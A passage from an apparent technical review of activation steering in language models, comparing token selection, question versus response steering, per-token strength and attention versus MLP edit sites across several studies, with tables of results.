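limited to the range from 0 to 1. The error $e_t$ is the amount by which the token falls short of a target alignment, and $\bar e_t$ is a running average of the errors. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.3, both $\kappa$ values are 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.5. After a stretch with no errors, a token with an error of 1 gets a probability of 0.6. If the next two tokens also have errors of 1, their probabilities are 0.65 and about 0.68. A long drift away from the behaviour therefore attracts more steering than a brief one.

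Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language and towards fear or sadness. When they steered the fewest tokens, CFP and CLABS changed the text two to three times as much as the random and uncertainty-based methods did. For fear and sadness, steering about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them. A classifier scored the emotion, and a few strongly emotional words might have been enough to produce a high score.

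The choice of tokens also affected quality. The next table shows what the anti-toxicity vector did to Gemma's replies to ordinary instructions. Higher perplexity means less fluent text.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Share of replies a judge preferred to the unsteered one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |

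Every steered row uses the same vector and layer. Two experimenters could therefore report very different coherence for the same site only because one of them steered every token. All of these edits were to the residual stream, so the study doesn't show whether choosing tokens carefully would help attention and MLP outputs equally.

### Steering the question as well as the response

Experiments more often differ in whether they also steer the user's question. This made little difference in Heyman and Vandeputte's *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). They steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts, and compared persona grades at a coherence of 80 out of 100. The table gives averages over the three personas for single-layer vectors trained to imitate the effect of a prompt requesting the persona.

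| Strength of the edit | Tokens steered | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every token | Response | 78.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| Same at every token | Question and response | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Varies by token | Response | 91.8 | 99.1 | 87.2 |
| Varies by token | Question and response | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

With a second training objective included, there were twelve such comparisons. Steering only the response did better in seven, and the largest gap in either direction was 7.7 points.

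Varying the strength mattered more, adding 11 to 14 points when Heyman and Vandeputte steered only the response. The idea came from measuring what a persona prompt does to the residual stream. It changes activations strongly at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and places where the reply could turn in different directions, and barely at others. Their method imitates this by computing a strength from the current activation:

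$$\lambda(h) = \max(0,\; h\cdot w + b)$$

The vector $w$ and the number $b$ come from training. If $h\cdot w + b$ is negative, the token gets no steering at all.

The source of the vector could matter even more. In Llama-3.2-3B, a difference-in-means vector scored 46.1 and a trained one scored 78.1 when both were applied to the same layer and tokens at a constant strength. In Qwen the two were almost equal (74.8 and 73.5). The number of layers also had a large effect. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered every layer of Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream instead of one, the score for constant steering of question and response rose from 79.3 to 98.9.

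### How far depth and timing explain the site results

These effects are large enough to explain several of the earlier differences between sites, but the earlier comparisons varied widely in how much they controlled for depth.

| Comparison | Layers | Attention edit | MLP edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate in Llama (Genadi and colleagues) | Several heads against mostly one MLP layer | 25.0% | 44.4% |
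| Facts changed with MEGA (Cao and colleagues) | Same range for both sites | 94–98% | 0–3% |
| Mathematics in Qwen (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*) | Layer 25 for both sites | 36.2% | 38.2% |

Lower figures are better in the sycophancy row, and higher figures are better in the other two. The number of layers edited is most likely to have distorted the sycophancy result, because spreading an edit over more layers can improve the result even when the site stays the same. Genadi and colleagues tried editing several MLP layers at once and saw no improvement, but they kept the strength per layer constant. Deng and colleagues' study of personality edits has a similar problem in the other direction, because it compared edits to neurons in many layers with an ActAdd edit in one layer.

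Cao and colleagues used the same layers for both sites, so depth can't explain the MEGA result. The learned edits are the likely cause. Of the three comparisons, only the mathematics one trained a fixed vector separately for each site in one layer, and there the gap between the sites almost disappeared. That comparison covers one layer of one model, so it can't show that the two sites are equivalent in general.

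In their persona experiments, Izawa and colleagues also use the same layer when they compare the Style Modulation Heads with larger sites, but they chose a layer that suited attention. Heyman and Vandeputte found that in eight of nine combinations of model and persona, the layer that earlier work had found best for steering was the last one where the persona prompt made a large new change to the stream, or the one just after it. If attention makes that change, a vector extracted from attention in that layer will contain much of the persona, while one from the same layer's MLP may contain little, and matching the layers wouldn't remove this difference.

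The choice of tokens is less likely to explain differences between sites within a single study, since experimenters usually steer the same tokens at every site. It matters more when comparing studies. For example, Chawla and Dhiman changed one neuron at every position of the prompt and reply, while Turner and colleagues added their wedding vector only at the start of the prompt.

The effect of steering particular tokens also depends on the layer. Editing the activations at a prompt's opening words in layer 6 can influence the whole reply, but editing them in the last layer cannot, whether the edit targets MLP or attention activations.
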